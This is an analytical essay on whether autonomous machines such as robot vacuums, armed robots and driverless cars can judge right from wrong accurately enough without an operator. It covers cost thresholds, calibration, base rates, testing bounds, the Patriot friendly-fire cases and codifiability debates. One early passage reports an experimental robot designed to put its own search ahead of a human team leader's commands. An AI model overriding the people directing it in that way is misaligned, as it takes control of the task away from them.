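# Moral judgment by autonomous machines without their operators, and whether it can be accurate enough for high-stakes use

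## Machines that must judge right and wrong without an operator

An autonomous machine, once started, chooses its actions for some time without outside control. Robot vacuum cleaners work this way, as do weapons that search an area and fire at whatever their software classifies as a target. A vacuum may run into a sleeping cat, and an armed robot may shoot a farmer because its software misclassified a hoe as a rifle. A person at the controls could have noticed the cat or the hoe and held back, but without an operator, the machine must do this itself.

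Machine ethics studies how robots and other AI systems can themselves behave ethically, rather than how people should behave when they build and use them. Moral judgment here means deciding, in a given situation, which action is permitted, required or forbidden. This definition does not require consciousness. A chess program picks legal moves without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything, and a machine might pick permissible actions in the same way. The harder question is whether it could do so accurately enough for people to rely on it when a mistake could kill someone.

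### Who chooses the action

An operator chooses a teleoperated machine's actions from a distance in real time. A supervised machine chooses its own actions while an operator watches and can step in. An autonomous machine acts without either kind of help. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office, defines autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without any external control, once the machine is running, for extended periods and "at least in some areas of operation". The study counts the Predator, a drone that crews fly from the ground, as a robot because it makes some decisions on its own, such as navigation, whereas a remote-controlled toy car makes none. An aircraft can therefore navigate autonomously while an operator controls its firing, which is the function that matters for moral purposes.

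Autonomy also comes in degrees. Scheutz and Crowell, in *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, compare two commands to an unmanned rover. The rover has almost nothing to decide when told to "go straight 10 meters", but a great deal when told to find signs of layering in a rock. In one of their experiments, a robot took orders from a human team leader. Its designers had decided in advance that if the pair had not found a place to transmit their data two minutes into the three-minute task, the robot would put that search ahead of the leader's commands.

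Machines can also have less human supervision than they appear to. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) presents the separate views of eight machine ethicists and commentators on whether machines need moral capacities. Byford remarks that many decisions come too fast for any person to consider, and cites a doubt raised in research on driverless cars about whether the people inside will stay alert.

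Losing its radio link can move a machine from one end of this scale to the other in a second. A drone that has just lost contact with its operator still has to circle, fly home, land, or carry on with the mission. Somebody chose that behaviour in advance, without knowing what would be underneath the aircraft when the link failed. Builders of teleoperated machines therefore cannot ignore the problem of the missing operator, at least if radio silence or jamming is likely.

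### The argument from the operator's absence

Why should the missing operator be a moral problem as well as a technical one? The reasoning goes like this:

1. Some situations call for moral judgment.
2. A teleoperated machine gets that judgment from its operator.
3. An autonomous machine cannot, because nobody is choosing its actions at the time.
4. So an autonomous machine that could meet such a situation must judge for itself, or people must keep it out of such situations, or it will act without judgment.

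*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* plausibly argues that the agency of a remotely operated android is its operator's agency, so anyone who resents the android resents the operator.

People part ways over which situations call for moral judgment. Fabio Fossa, another of the contributors to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, looks at the task. If a human being has to exercise moral agency to do it, then anyone who hands the task to an autonomous machine hands over a moral role as well. Driving is Fossa's example. Society can forbid the driverless car, or let manufacturers ignore the moral side of driving, or require them to build in something that deals with it. Fossa prefers the last and thinks it naive to expect that moral considerations alone will decide what gets automated. There is also the option of a machine that freezes whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation.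 Fossa's complaint is that such a machine would no longer be autonomous and would lose its appeal. A worse difficulty, to my mind's eye of an engineer at least, would be

 the timing: to freeze at the right moment, the machine has to detect that the situation is a moral one, and that detection is already part of the judgment.

An autonomous machine cannot get a moral judgment from a person at the time, but it can carry out judgments that its designers made earlier. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum because somebody decided that it should. The philosopher James Moor built a well-known classification around this difference, which Formosa and Ryan illustrate in *Making Moral Machines*. A plain kettle that can burn a hand is an "ethical impact agent" simply because it can do harm or good. A cash machine and a kettle with a circuit breaker are implicit ethical agents. Their design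 keeps their behaviour acceptable, but they contain no moral rules. An explicit ethical agent contains such rules and applies them to the case at hand. Formosa and Ryan imagine a crude one, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software meant to stop a weapon from firing unlawfully, is a more serious attempt at an explicit agent.

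Moor's last category, the full ethical agent, adds consciousness, intentionality and free will, which the argument above does not require. The argument also does not require the three conditions that Sullins sets for real moral agency in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, only the first of which is independence from programmers and operators. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor has the modest hope that robots may someday decide well "at least in limited situations".

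Alejandro Rosas, in the joint paper, says that stored judgments are enough while the range of facts is narrow and the moral rules are few. The programmer then writes instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x", and only the programmer reasons about ethics. Explicit moral reasoning becomes necessary as machines handle a wider range of facts. In 2019 Alan Winfield, a roboticist and co-author, wrote that explicit ethical agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can answer moral questions and direct other machines, have since made it harder to tell explicit agents from implicit ones. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, placed the model GPT-3 near the grey area between the two.

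### Four steps from a situation to an action

How much of a moral judgment a designer can settle in advance depends on the steps it involves. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, divide a robot's processing into five stages: obtaining information, analysing it, generating possible actions, selecting one and performing it. They place the ethical part mainly in generating and selecting actions. For the vacuum and the weapon, it helps to include perception as well and to divide selection into smaller steps. The machine has to recognise what is there, identify the norms that apply, weigh them against each other, and then act or refrain.

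Most of the vacuum's failures will be in recognition. Its sensors may miss the cat, or register it as the same kind of obstacle as a chair leg. Even with a perfect cat detector, the vacuum could fail at the next step if no instruction treats an animal differently from furniture. It will rarely have to weigh competing considerations, but it might if an old, nervous dog were sleeping in the only dirty corner. It would then have to either make the dog move or clean the corner later, which would only leave a patch of dust in the meantime.

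The main norms for the weapon come from the laws of war. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

The armed robot in the opening example fails to tell a hoe from a rifle, which is an error of recognition. Even if it had identified the object correctly, it would still have had to judge whether the person holding it was a lawful target. A person with a rifle may be a soldier, a shepherd guarding a flock, or a soldier who is surrendering, and the law protects the surrendering soldier, who was a lawful target a minute earlier. The weapon could identify everything in the scene correctly and still apply the wrong norm.

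Proportionality is hard to program because it requires weighing harm to bystanders against military value, and there is no agreed standard for how many bystanders' lives would be too many for destroying a truck. The truck's military value also depends on the commander's plans, which the weapon's cameras can't detect. This raises some doubt about Rosas's account, because even if a weapon operates in a narrow setting with only two rules to follow, its programmer might be unable to list the answers beforehand.

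The machine must then decide whether to fire. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Some doubt is always present, so a designer has to set a threshold for how much doubt should prevent firing, based on the harm each kind of error would do. Holding fire is usually the safe default. It is less safe for a robot guarding a camp, because people in the camp could be killed if the robot holds fire on someone who turns out to have a real rifle.

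### Safe machines instead of moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make an influential objection to this line of thought in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is surrounded by vulnerable people, and its trainers make sure it is reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works on matters of life and death, but the human dispatcher still makes the decision. They argue that if every device that might harm someone needed moral reasoning, fridges and alarm clocks would need it too.

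Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose ordinary safety measures instead, such as putting sensors on lift doors and guards on lawn mowers, and keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. Where a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it works. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not foresee its next move, but this endangered nobody because the program could do nothing else. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. In terms of the numbered argument, they choose to keep machines out of situations where the machines would have to judge right and wrong.

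Safety engineering could produce much of what looks like moral restraint in a machine. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) describes a standard order of preference in which designers remove a hazard if they can, add protective devices if they can't, and warn users about any remaining risk. The paper also describes how systems can fail safely. An AI system that can estimate its own uncertainty could ask a person to check a doubtful case, and a robot arm working beside people would move into a safe position before asking.

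Formosa and Ryan published the most direct reply in 2020. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but argue that safety is not enough in three sorts of case: when doing nothing lets harm happen, when one person's safety competes with another's, and when safety conflicts with a different value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. If handing the decision to a person is also impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable, the machine needs some moral capacity. Fossa's example of a conflict between values is a care robot that feeds a patient without ever hurting her. She decides, with a clear mind, to stop eating, but the robot carries on feeding her, which is wrong even though it is not unsafe.

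Restricting where a machine operates also has drawbacks. Robbins later proposed "envelopment", which means giving an AI system a closed environment whose inputs and limits people know, much as a dishwasher encloses the dishes it washes. For driverless cars, that would mean zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone else at risk from human drivers, and that a person or an animal could still break into the zone. The dispute remains open. Herzog finds other parts of the original critique unsatisfactory but does not contest its safety argument. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, observe that neither side explicitly argues from a specific school of ethics, which leaves it unclear what a machine's verdict would have to match to count as correct.

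The safety camp is right about the robot vacuum, and its critics Formosa and Ryan agree that vacuuming floors requires no advanced moral capacity. A low top speed and a soft bumper make a collision with a cat nearly harmless, whether or not the software can recognise the cat, and the owner can shut the cat in another room.

A lift door can be made safe by stopping it from closing on people, but a weapon must be able to harm people to be useful. To be safe for the right people, it has to distinguish those it may attack from those it may not, as the rule of distinction requires. Restricting where the weapon operates works better. Commanders could confine it to a stretch of sea they believe is empty of civilians and so make most of the judgment themselves in advance, but that judgment would no longer hold if a fishing boat drifted in.

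An autonomous weapon needs moral judgment by Formosa and Ryan's criteria, because proportionality requires weighing some people's safety against a military gain, and there may be no time or no radio link to ask anyone. But they see reason either to ban robots designed to kill or to think very carefully before deploying them, and suggest that people may want to keep a human in the decision. The need for moral judgment also doesn't show that a machine is capable of it. Lin and colleagues would accept an imperfect machine if it did better on the battlefield than human soldiers, above all by committing fewer unlawful acts. They call this a low standard, but add that programming a robot to obey the laws of war may be less simple than it seems.

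## How accurate a judgment must be when an error can kill

A machine that decides whether to act can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acting when it should have refrained, as when an armed robot guarding a camp shoots a farmer carrying a hoe. A false negative is refraining when it should have acted, as when the robot lets a gunman walk into the camp. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so how accurate the machine must be depends on how bad each error is.

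### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that acting is right, which for a weapon means that the threat is real. Let A be the cost of acting wrongly and R the cost of refraining wrongly. A machine that acts will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)A on average. Refraining costs pR on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)A < pR, which rearranges to p > A/(A + R).

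The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. It follows from a general rule in decision theory, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. The usual reference in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8.

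The robot vacuum might have to decide whether to drive over a dark shape that is either dirt or the cat's tail. Its bumper is soft, so bumping the tail is only a little worse than leaving a patch of carpet dirty. If it is one and a half times as bad, the threshold is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and the vacuum can drive on even with a four in ten chance of being wrong.

Suppose the designers of a weapon count killing a harmless person as 99 times as bad as wrongly holding fire. The weapon should then fire only if the threat is more than 99% likely to be real. If they count it as 999 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%.

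The 99 is an input to the formula, and whoever chooses it makes a moral judgment in advance. So does a designer who picks a confidence level without considering how bad each kind of error is. Setting a weapon to fire at 90% confidence means treating a wrongful killing as nine times as bad as a missed threat, even if the designer didn't intend that.

If ten people would die when the sentry robot guarding a camp wrongly holds fire, and one when it wrongly fires, the threshold for firing drops to 1/11. The robot may then shoot a person who is probably harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the rule in Additional Protocol I that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A designer could raise A, the weight on wrongly firing, until the threshold looked lawful, but the formula would then only record a threshold set by the law.

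### Why 99% has to mean 99%

The threshold works only if the machine is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Of all the cases it rates at 99%, about 99 in 100 should turn out as predicted. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate if the classifier is overconfident.

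Tests of language models suggest how large the gap between confidence and accuracy can be. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models from six laboratories answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, averaging about 98%, and was right about 82% of the time. A weapon with the same gap would clear a threshold of 0.98 while being wrong 18 times in 100. With A at 99 and R at 1, the expected harm from each decision to fire would be 0.18 × 99, or about 18, against 0.82 for holding fire. The test had only 41 questions, and its automatic marking counted some correct answers as wrong, so the true gap was probably smaller. The gap also varies between models. In the same confidence band, Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when it had only the relevant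 documents and about five points overconfident when it had to search the whole folder.

A machine can also rank cases well but estimate their probabilities badly. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to pick open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and solved 10.3%. Yet about 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher rating than one it failed to solve. That ranking is useful to a mathematician deciding what to try first, but the ratings are too inaccurate to use with a threshold, since the model solved only three of the nine problems it rated at 80% or more.

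Calibration is possible, however. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, penalising the squared difference between stated probability and outcome. The best two models scored 0.103 and a human volunteer scored 0.105, where lower is better. But five of the 15 did worse than a guesser who claimed 25% confidence on every four-way question, some of them despite reasonable accuracy. One volunteer is a weak human baseline, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, the result shows that a buyer cannot infer a model's calibration from its accuracy score.

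For machines that move, it also matters when confidence is measured. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. Calibration improved until the task was about half done, then levelled off or got worse. The confidence score was based on the model's confidence in its next movement, which is not quite the same as confidence that the task will succeed. It can be high even after the arm has made a mistake, such as knocking over a bottle.

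A high average success rate can hide dangerous failures. When *VLAConf* (2026) changed the lighting or the meaning of the task, one robot model still mostly succeeded, but its confidence estimates scored badly, apparently because it was very confident in a few of its failures. A weapon's designer should worry most about such failures, because a confidence threshold would not stop them.

A machine with a fixed decision threshold needs accurate probabilities only near that threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, because small errors well above or below it don't change the decision. Calibration across the whole range becomes valuable when the harm from each kind of error changes, or when the machine moves to a place where real threats are rarer.

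### When threats are rare

Suppose an armed robot watches 10,000 people go by, and 100 of them are threats. It correctly classifies 95% of the threats and 95% of the harmless people. It therefore flags 95 threats and misses five, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless people, which is 495. So 84% of the 590 people it flags are harmless.

When only one person in 100 is a threat, a robot that is 95% accurate will be wrong about most of the people it flags, because the harmless people it flags by mistake will outnumber the threats. Most people find this surprising, since "95% accurate" sounds as if only one flagged person in twenty would be harmless. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a robot that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, judging 9,900 people out of 10,000 correctly while missing every threat.

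How low would the false-positive rate have to go? The table keeps everything else fixed, including the 95 threats found.

| Harmless people wrongly flagged | Number, out of 9,900 | Share of all flagged who are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 84% |
| 1% | 99 | 51% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 1% |

Reducing the share of flagged people who are harmless to 10% requires a false-positive rate near 0.1%, nearly fifty times lower than the robot's original rate. The weapon with a threshold of 0.99 needs at least the accuracy in the bottom row of the table, about one mistake in 9,900 harmless people. These figures hold only for this crowd because they depend on the proportion of people who are threats. If one person in ten were a threat, the original robot would flag 950 threats and 450 harmless people, and the harmless share would fall to 32%.

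American air defences faced the same problem in Iraq in 2003. The Patriot, a missile battery that shoots down ballistic missiles, operated largely automatically. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With some 60 batteries deployed, there may have been millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very improbable failure could be expected to occur. Patriots fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three crew members died.

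The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of such incidents at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of eleven. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel, compared them with the number of flights instead. With more than 15,800 flights by mid-April and two suspected shootdowns, he gave a success rate of about 99.8%, though those figures work out closer to 99.99%. A pilot about to take off would reasonably want the rate per flight, but anyone deciding whether to let the battery fire on its own needs the 18%, because it measures how often the battery's engagements were errors.

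### One error after another, and the same error everywhere

A moral judgment takes several steps, and each can fail. Suppose a machine recognises what is in front of it correctly 98% of the time, picks the right norm 95% of the time and weighs the considerations correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the judgment wrong, the machine judges correctly about 88% of the time (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95). To reach 99% overall, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

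The assumption that the errors are independent has a limited effect on the total. If the three kinds of error never fell on the same case, the total would still round to 88%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 95%, the rate of the weakest step. The other assumption is weaker, because errors can cancel out. A robot that mistakes a hoe for a rifle and then wrongly concludes that armed men are protected will leave the farmer alone, though nobody would want to rely on errors cancelling out in this way.

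Accuracy on multi-step problems can fall further than multiplying the accuracy of each step would predict. When Sánchez mixed the evidence with irrelevant documents, the six models answered between 92% and 100% of two-step questions correctly, averaging about 97%. If steps were independent and equally accurate in longer problems, the models would answer about 93% of five-step questions correctly. They answered between 38% and 71%. There were only seven five-step questions, and the number of steps was the test designer's own label, but a drop that large suggests that longer problems also contain harder steps.

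Robots that run the same software can all make the same mistake. Imagine 1,000 sentry robots and a new farm tool that looks a bit like a rifle. It is more realistic to assume a 1% chance that their shared software cannot tell the tool from a rifle than a separate 1% chance of error for each robot. With separate chances, about ten robots would misread the tool. With a shared flaw, all 1,000 would, perhaps on the same morning. The average number of errors is ten either way, but a shared flaw removes the chance to learn from the first mistake before the others happen. However, one software repair would fix every robot, while no single correction would fix 1,000 human sentries.

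The Patriot batteries depended on a common electronic system to tell friend from foe, and the Defense Science Board judged that it "performed very poorly". The problem had already appeared many times in training exercises.

Having a second machine from another maker check the first would help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Sánchez found that models across six laboratories tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after a revised marking. If two checkers were each wrong 5% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. With a correlation of 0.21, both would be wrong in about 1.2% of cases, five times as often.

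### What testing can prove

If a machine gets through n independent trials without failing, its testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A machine with failure rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of passing all n trials, and this chance equals 5% when f is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Missing data as data* calls this bound the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show that a weapon errs less than once in a million decisions, its testers need about three million trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 4.7 million trials.

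The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Fleets have since grown far beyond that, so the obstacle wasn't absolute. But cars could build up those miles on public roads with a person ready to take the wheel, and it's hard to think of an equivalent way to test a weapon.

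Small tests can still provide useful evidence against high failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful requests put to a language model. If the model refuses them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.6%, which is good evidence against a rate of 1%. But the result hardly helps distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because the model would be nearly as likely to refuse every request at either rate.

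All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand foggy miles driven in one night are not a thousand separate trials, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence remains when an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. A weapon's trials may also differ from its real use because an enemy can study what it was tested on and do something else.

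Evidence that a machine is safe can also lose value when its software or surroundings change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that each new version of a driverless car's software needs some road testing of its own, and that results from earlier versions probably cannot be carried over if the software uses machine learning. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered how far a car's safe driving record in winter was evidence of its safety in summer, with the car itself unchanged. In their example, which assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 winter trials without a failure were worth about 120 summer ones.

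Engineers can shorten the testing by combining road miles with evidence from a car's design and verification. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this with a method based on the most pessimistic assumptions the prior evidence allows. Engineers can also release a machine in stages, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes, keeping the risk small at first and widening its use as safe experience builds up. Staged release seems sensible for cars, but with a weapon the evidence would come from using it on people.

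Systems can also fail in ways nobody has thought of. If new kinds of failure keep appearing during testing, there are probably more to come. As a rough guide, if five out of 1,000 test runs each produced a kind of failure seen in no other run, the chance that the next run brings a new kind is about 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on that chance that stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. The bound does not measure how bad an unseen failure would be.

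Testers must also be able to tell whether each judgment was correct. They can do this for recognition, because the object was either a hoe or a rifle. Proportionality has no agreed standard, so three million trials would first need three million verdicts that people accept as correct.

### Asking a person, and having nobody to ask

The threshold formula leaves out a third option, deferral, in which the machine passes the decision to a person. Deferral has its own expected loss, D, which covers the delay, the use of the person's attention and the chance that the person gets it wrong. Deferring is best when D is lower than both the expected loss from acting, (1 − p)A, and the expected loss from refraining, pR.

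If D is 0.2 in the weapon example, where A is 99 and R is 1, the weapon should hold fire on its own when the threat is less than 20% likely to be real, and fire on its own only when that likelihood is above about 99.8%. In the wide range between, it should ask a person, who therefore makes all the hard decisions.

When the radio link fails, the band disappears and the single threshold of 0.99 applies again. The weapon then holds fire in most of the cases that would have gone to a person. But for a threat rated between 99% and 99.8%, the formula has the weapon fire instead of referring the decision to a person. A designer can prevent this by keeping the higher threshold when there is no link, but the weapon will then miss more threats.

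Delay has much the same effect as a broken link, even when the operator is on duty, in contact and fully attentive. If an answer takes ten seconds and the attack takes five, asking has the same result as holding fire, so D is at least as large as the expected harm from holding fire.

Deferral also catches only the errors for which the machine reports low confidence. In Sánchez's test, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, though the share falls to about half under the revised marking. If the machine had deferred to a person only when its confidence was below 80%, no one would have seen those mistakes.

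A machine that can safely wait can start with a less certain judgment. Zollo and Zemel describe a robot arm that has to put a wine bottle on a rack. The arm can keep going with low confidence at the start because it is still far from the bottle and can keep looking. They try out a rule that stops the arm only if its confidence is low and the gripper is within a few inches of an object. The rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over in one run, but it would also have interrupted a grasp that succeeded in another.

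### Machines that cannot simply stop

Holding fire, stopping the brush and keeping the gripper still are safe defaults because they do little harm when the machine is unsure. A calibrated machine's expected harm is highest at the threshold, where acting and refraining are equally harmful on average. The expected harm there is AR/(A + R), or 0.99 for the weapon with A at 99 and R at 1. However confused the situation, holding fire keeps the weapon's expected harm at or below that level.

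If R is also raised to 99, so that refraining wrongly is as bad as acting wrongly, the worst case rises to 49.5, fifty times as high as before. This machine needs better judgment, even though its threshold of 0.5 looks more lenient than 0.99, because refraining is no longer the safer choice when it is unsure.

A car at motorway speed has no reliably safe default. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, the lorry behind may hit it, and if it doesn't brake for a child, it kills the child. Engineers can make stopping safer by having the car drive more slowly where its sensors are unsure, since stopping from 15 miles an hour endangers hardly anyone. The car has to slow down before the doubtful object appears.

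Missile defence has even fewer safe alternatives. A battery that holds fire against a real warhead lets it land, and in Iraq the coalition feared chemical warheads. The task also can't be slowed down. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would need the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software. It found this design poorly suited to a month with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, and recommended more operator control and safe return corridors for aircraft. The corridors would help at any pace of attack, because they reduce the number of friendly aircraft the battery has to judge. More operator control helps only if operators have time to use it, and the board expected future wars to bring missiles and enemy aircraft at the same time.

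## Philosophical arguments on whether accuracy is possible and whether it would suffice

An error rate means little until someone has decided what counts as a correct verdict. The standard could be, for example, the law, the consensus of experts, the opinion of most people, or moral truth, if there is such a thing. A weapon could be accurate by one of these standards and badly wrong by another.

### Four standards of correctness

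The law of war lets each side attack the other's combatants, whoever started the war, so an invader's weapon may lawfully attack soldiers who are defending their country against an unjust invasion. Some philosophers of just war theory, the study of when war and killing in war are justified, think such attacks are wrong. These revisionists hold that soldiers fighting for a just cause have not lost their right not to be killed, as Simpson and Müller explain in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). If the invader's weapon hit only uniformed defenders and never a civilian, its legal record would be perfect, yet on the revisionist view every one of those killings would be wrong, at least if the defenders fought cleanly.

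Experts do not agree about this soldier, so a tester who relied on them would have to leave the case out or accept either answer. Majority opinion nearly always yields a verdict, but it makes no distinction between a 55 to 45 split and a 99 to 1 split, and a poll in the invading country might give the opposite result to one in the invaded country. Moral truth would settle the matter whatever anybody thought, and majorities can be wrong about it, as they once were about slavery, but it is the only one of the four that a tester cannot look up. The law has the advantage that states have agreed to it, but it sets no definite limit on proportionality.

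Many moral cases are not controversial. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. It is hard to find a lawyer, a moral philosopher or a majority anywhere who would defend that. Rival moral theories also have more in common than the disputes between them suggest. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* quotes a philosopher's comment on a robot that chose its actions by their consequences. The philosopher wrote that any plausible theory must give consequences some weight, so the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration even if it couldn't choose the right action all things considered.

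A single accuracy score hides the difference between dilemmas and cases on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose a test has 90 agreed cases and ten dilemmas that split people evenly. One machine gets every agreed case right and matches the tester's chosen standard on five of the dilemmas. Another matches it on all ten dilemmas but gets five agreed cases wrong. Both score 95%, but the first machine departed from the standard only on questions that divide people, while the second may have shot five people who were surrendering. Testers should report the two kinds of case separately, and weapons buyers should care mostly about the agreed ones.

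### Whether anyone can write moral judgment down

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that no improvement in technology could remove. They published two in 2015. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) puts the first into three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
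2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

For step 2 they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle the code, he thought, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that people judge each case by its particulars, without general principles. For example, a rule against shooting anyone with raised hands seems to need an exception for a man holding up a detonator. That exception needs another if the object is a phone he is holding up to show that he is harmless.

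Not everyone accepts step 2. According to Scientific American, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill treated ethical decisions as "moral arithmetic", in which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure over pain. That would replace the list of principles with one calculation, though the machine would still have to predict the consequences of its actions and assign values to them. Even Mill wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) starts from the law instead, points to structural similarities between law and morality, and argues that the values behind the rule of law favour letting machines administer and enforce the law.

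If McDowell is right, a rule-following machine will sometimes be wrong, but we can't infer from his argument how often. A list of rules is incomplete whether it fails once in a thousand cases or once in ten million. The robot vacuum could run on a very short list, because its mistakes would only leave a corner dusty. Whether the weapon is accurate enough depends on its failure rate, which philosophical argument can't determine.

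Step 1 has held up less well. Philosophical Disquisitions objected at the time that programmers need not write the principles down. They could instead give a machine many sample cases and a method of statistical induction for finding its own principles, or in principle copy the workings of a human brain. By the following year, two of the three critics had come closer to this view. In *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) wrote that advances in machine learning had made worries about machine "understanding" moot, because programs such as AlphaGo could outperform people whether or not they understood what they were doing. Language models have since learned from vast amounts of human writing, including moral argument, without anyone giving them a complete moral code.

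The argument works only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both steps. McDowell's point concerned rules that people could state and apply mechanically. A learning system doesn't need rules of that kind, so step 1 is false if that is what "code" means. Step 1 could be defended by counting any program as a code, including a trained system's billions of numbers that nobody can read as principles, but step 2 would then need an argument that McDowell did not give.

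Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that practical wisdom, the capacity that Aristotle thought a virtuous person exercises, relies neither on rules nor on generalisation, so neither a machine that follows rules nor one that generalises from examples has it. They may well be right about Aristotle, but their conclusion is about whether a machine could be virtuous. A machine without virtue might still give the verdicts a virtuous person would give, and we would have to test it to find out.

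AlphaGo is a weaker precedent than Jenkins and Purves suggest. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. No comparable rules determine whether a moral verdict is correct, so a machine has to learn from examples that people have already judged, and those people must have used one of the four standards. The machine can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. If everyone who surrenders in its training pictures is waving a white flag, it may learn to spare people with flags and to shoot a wounded man who doesn't have one.

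Learning systems therefore show that accurate judgment is not impossible in principle. The remaining problem is the practical one of getting good examples and checking what the machine learned from them, and greater accuracy would solve it completely. All three machines have this problem, and they differ mainly in how many unusual cases they will meet and how serious the consequences would be.

### Telling a civilian from a combatant

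The roboticist Noel Sharkey objects on more practical grounds that machines lack the common sense needed to recognise a civilian. Sharkey and Suchman (2013) support this objection with three claims in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*.

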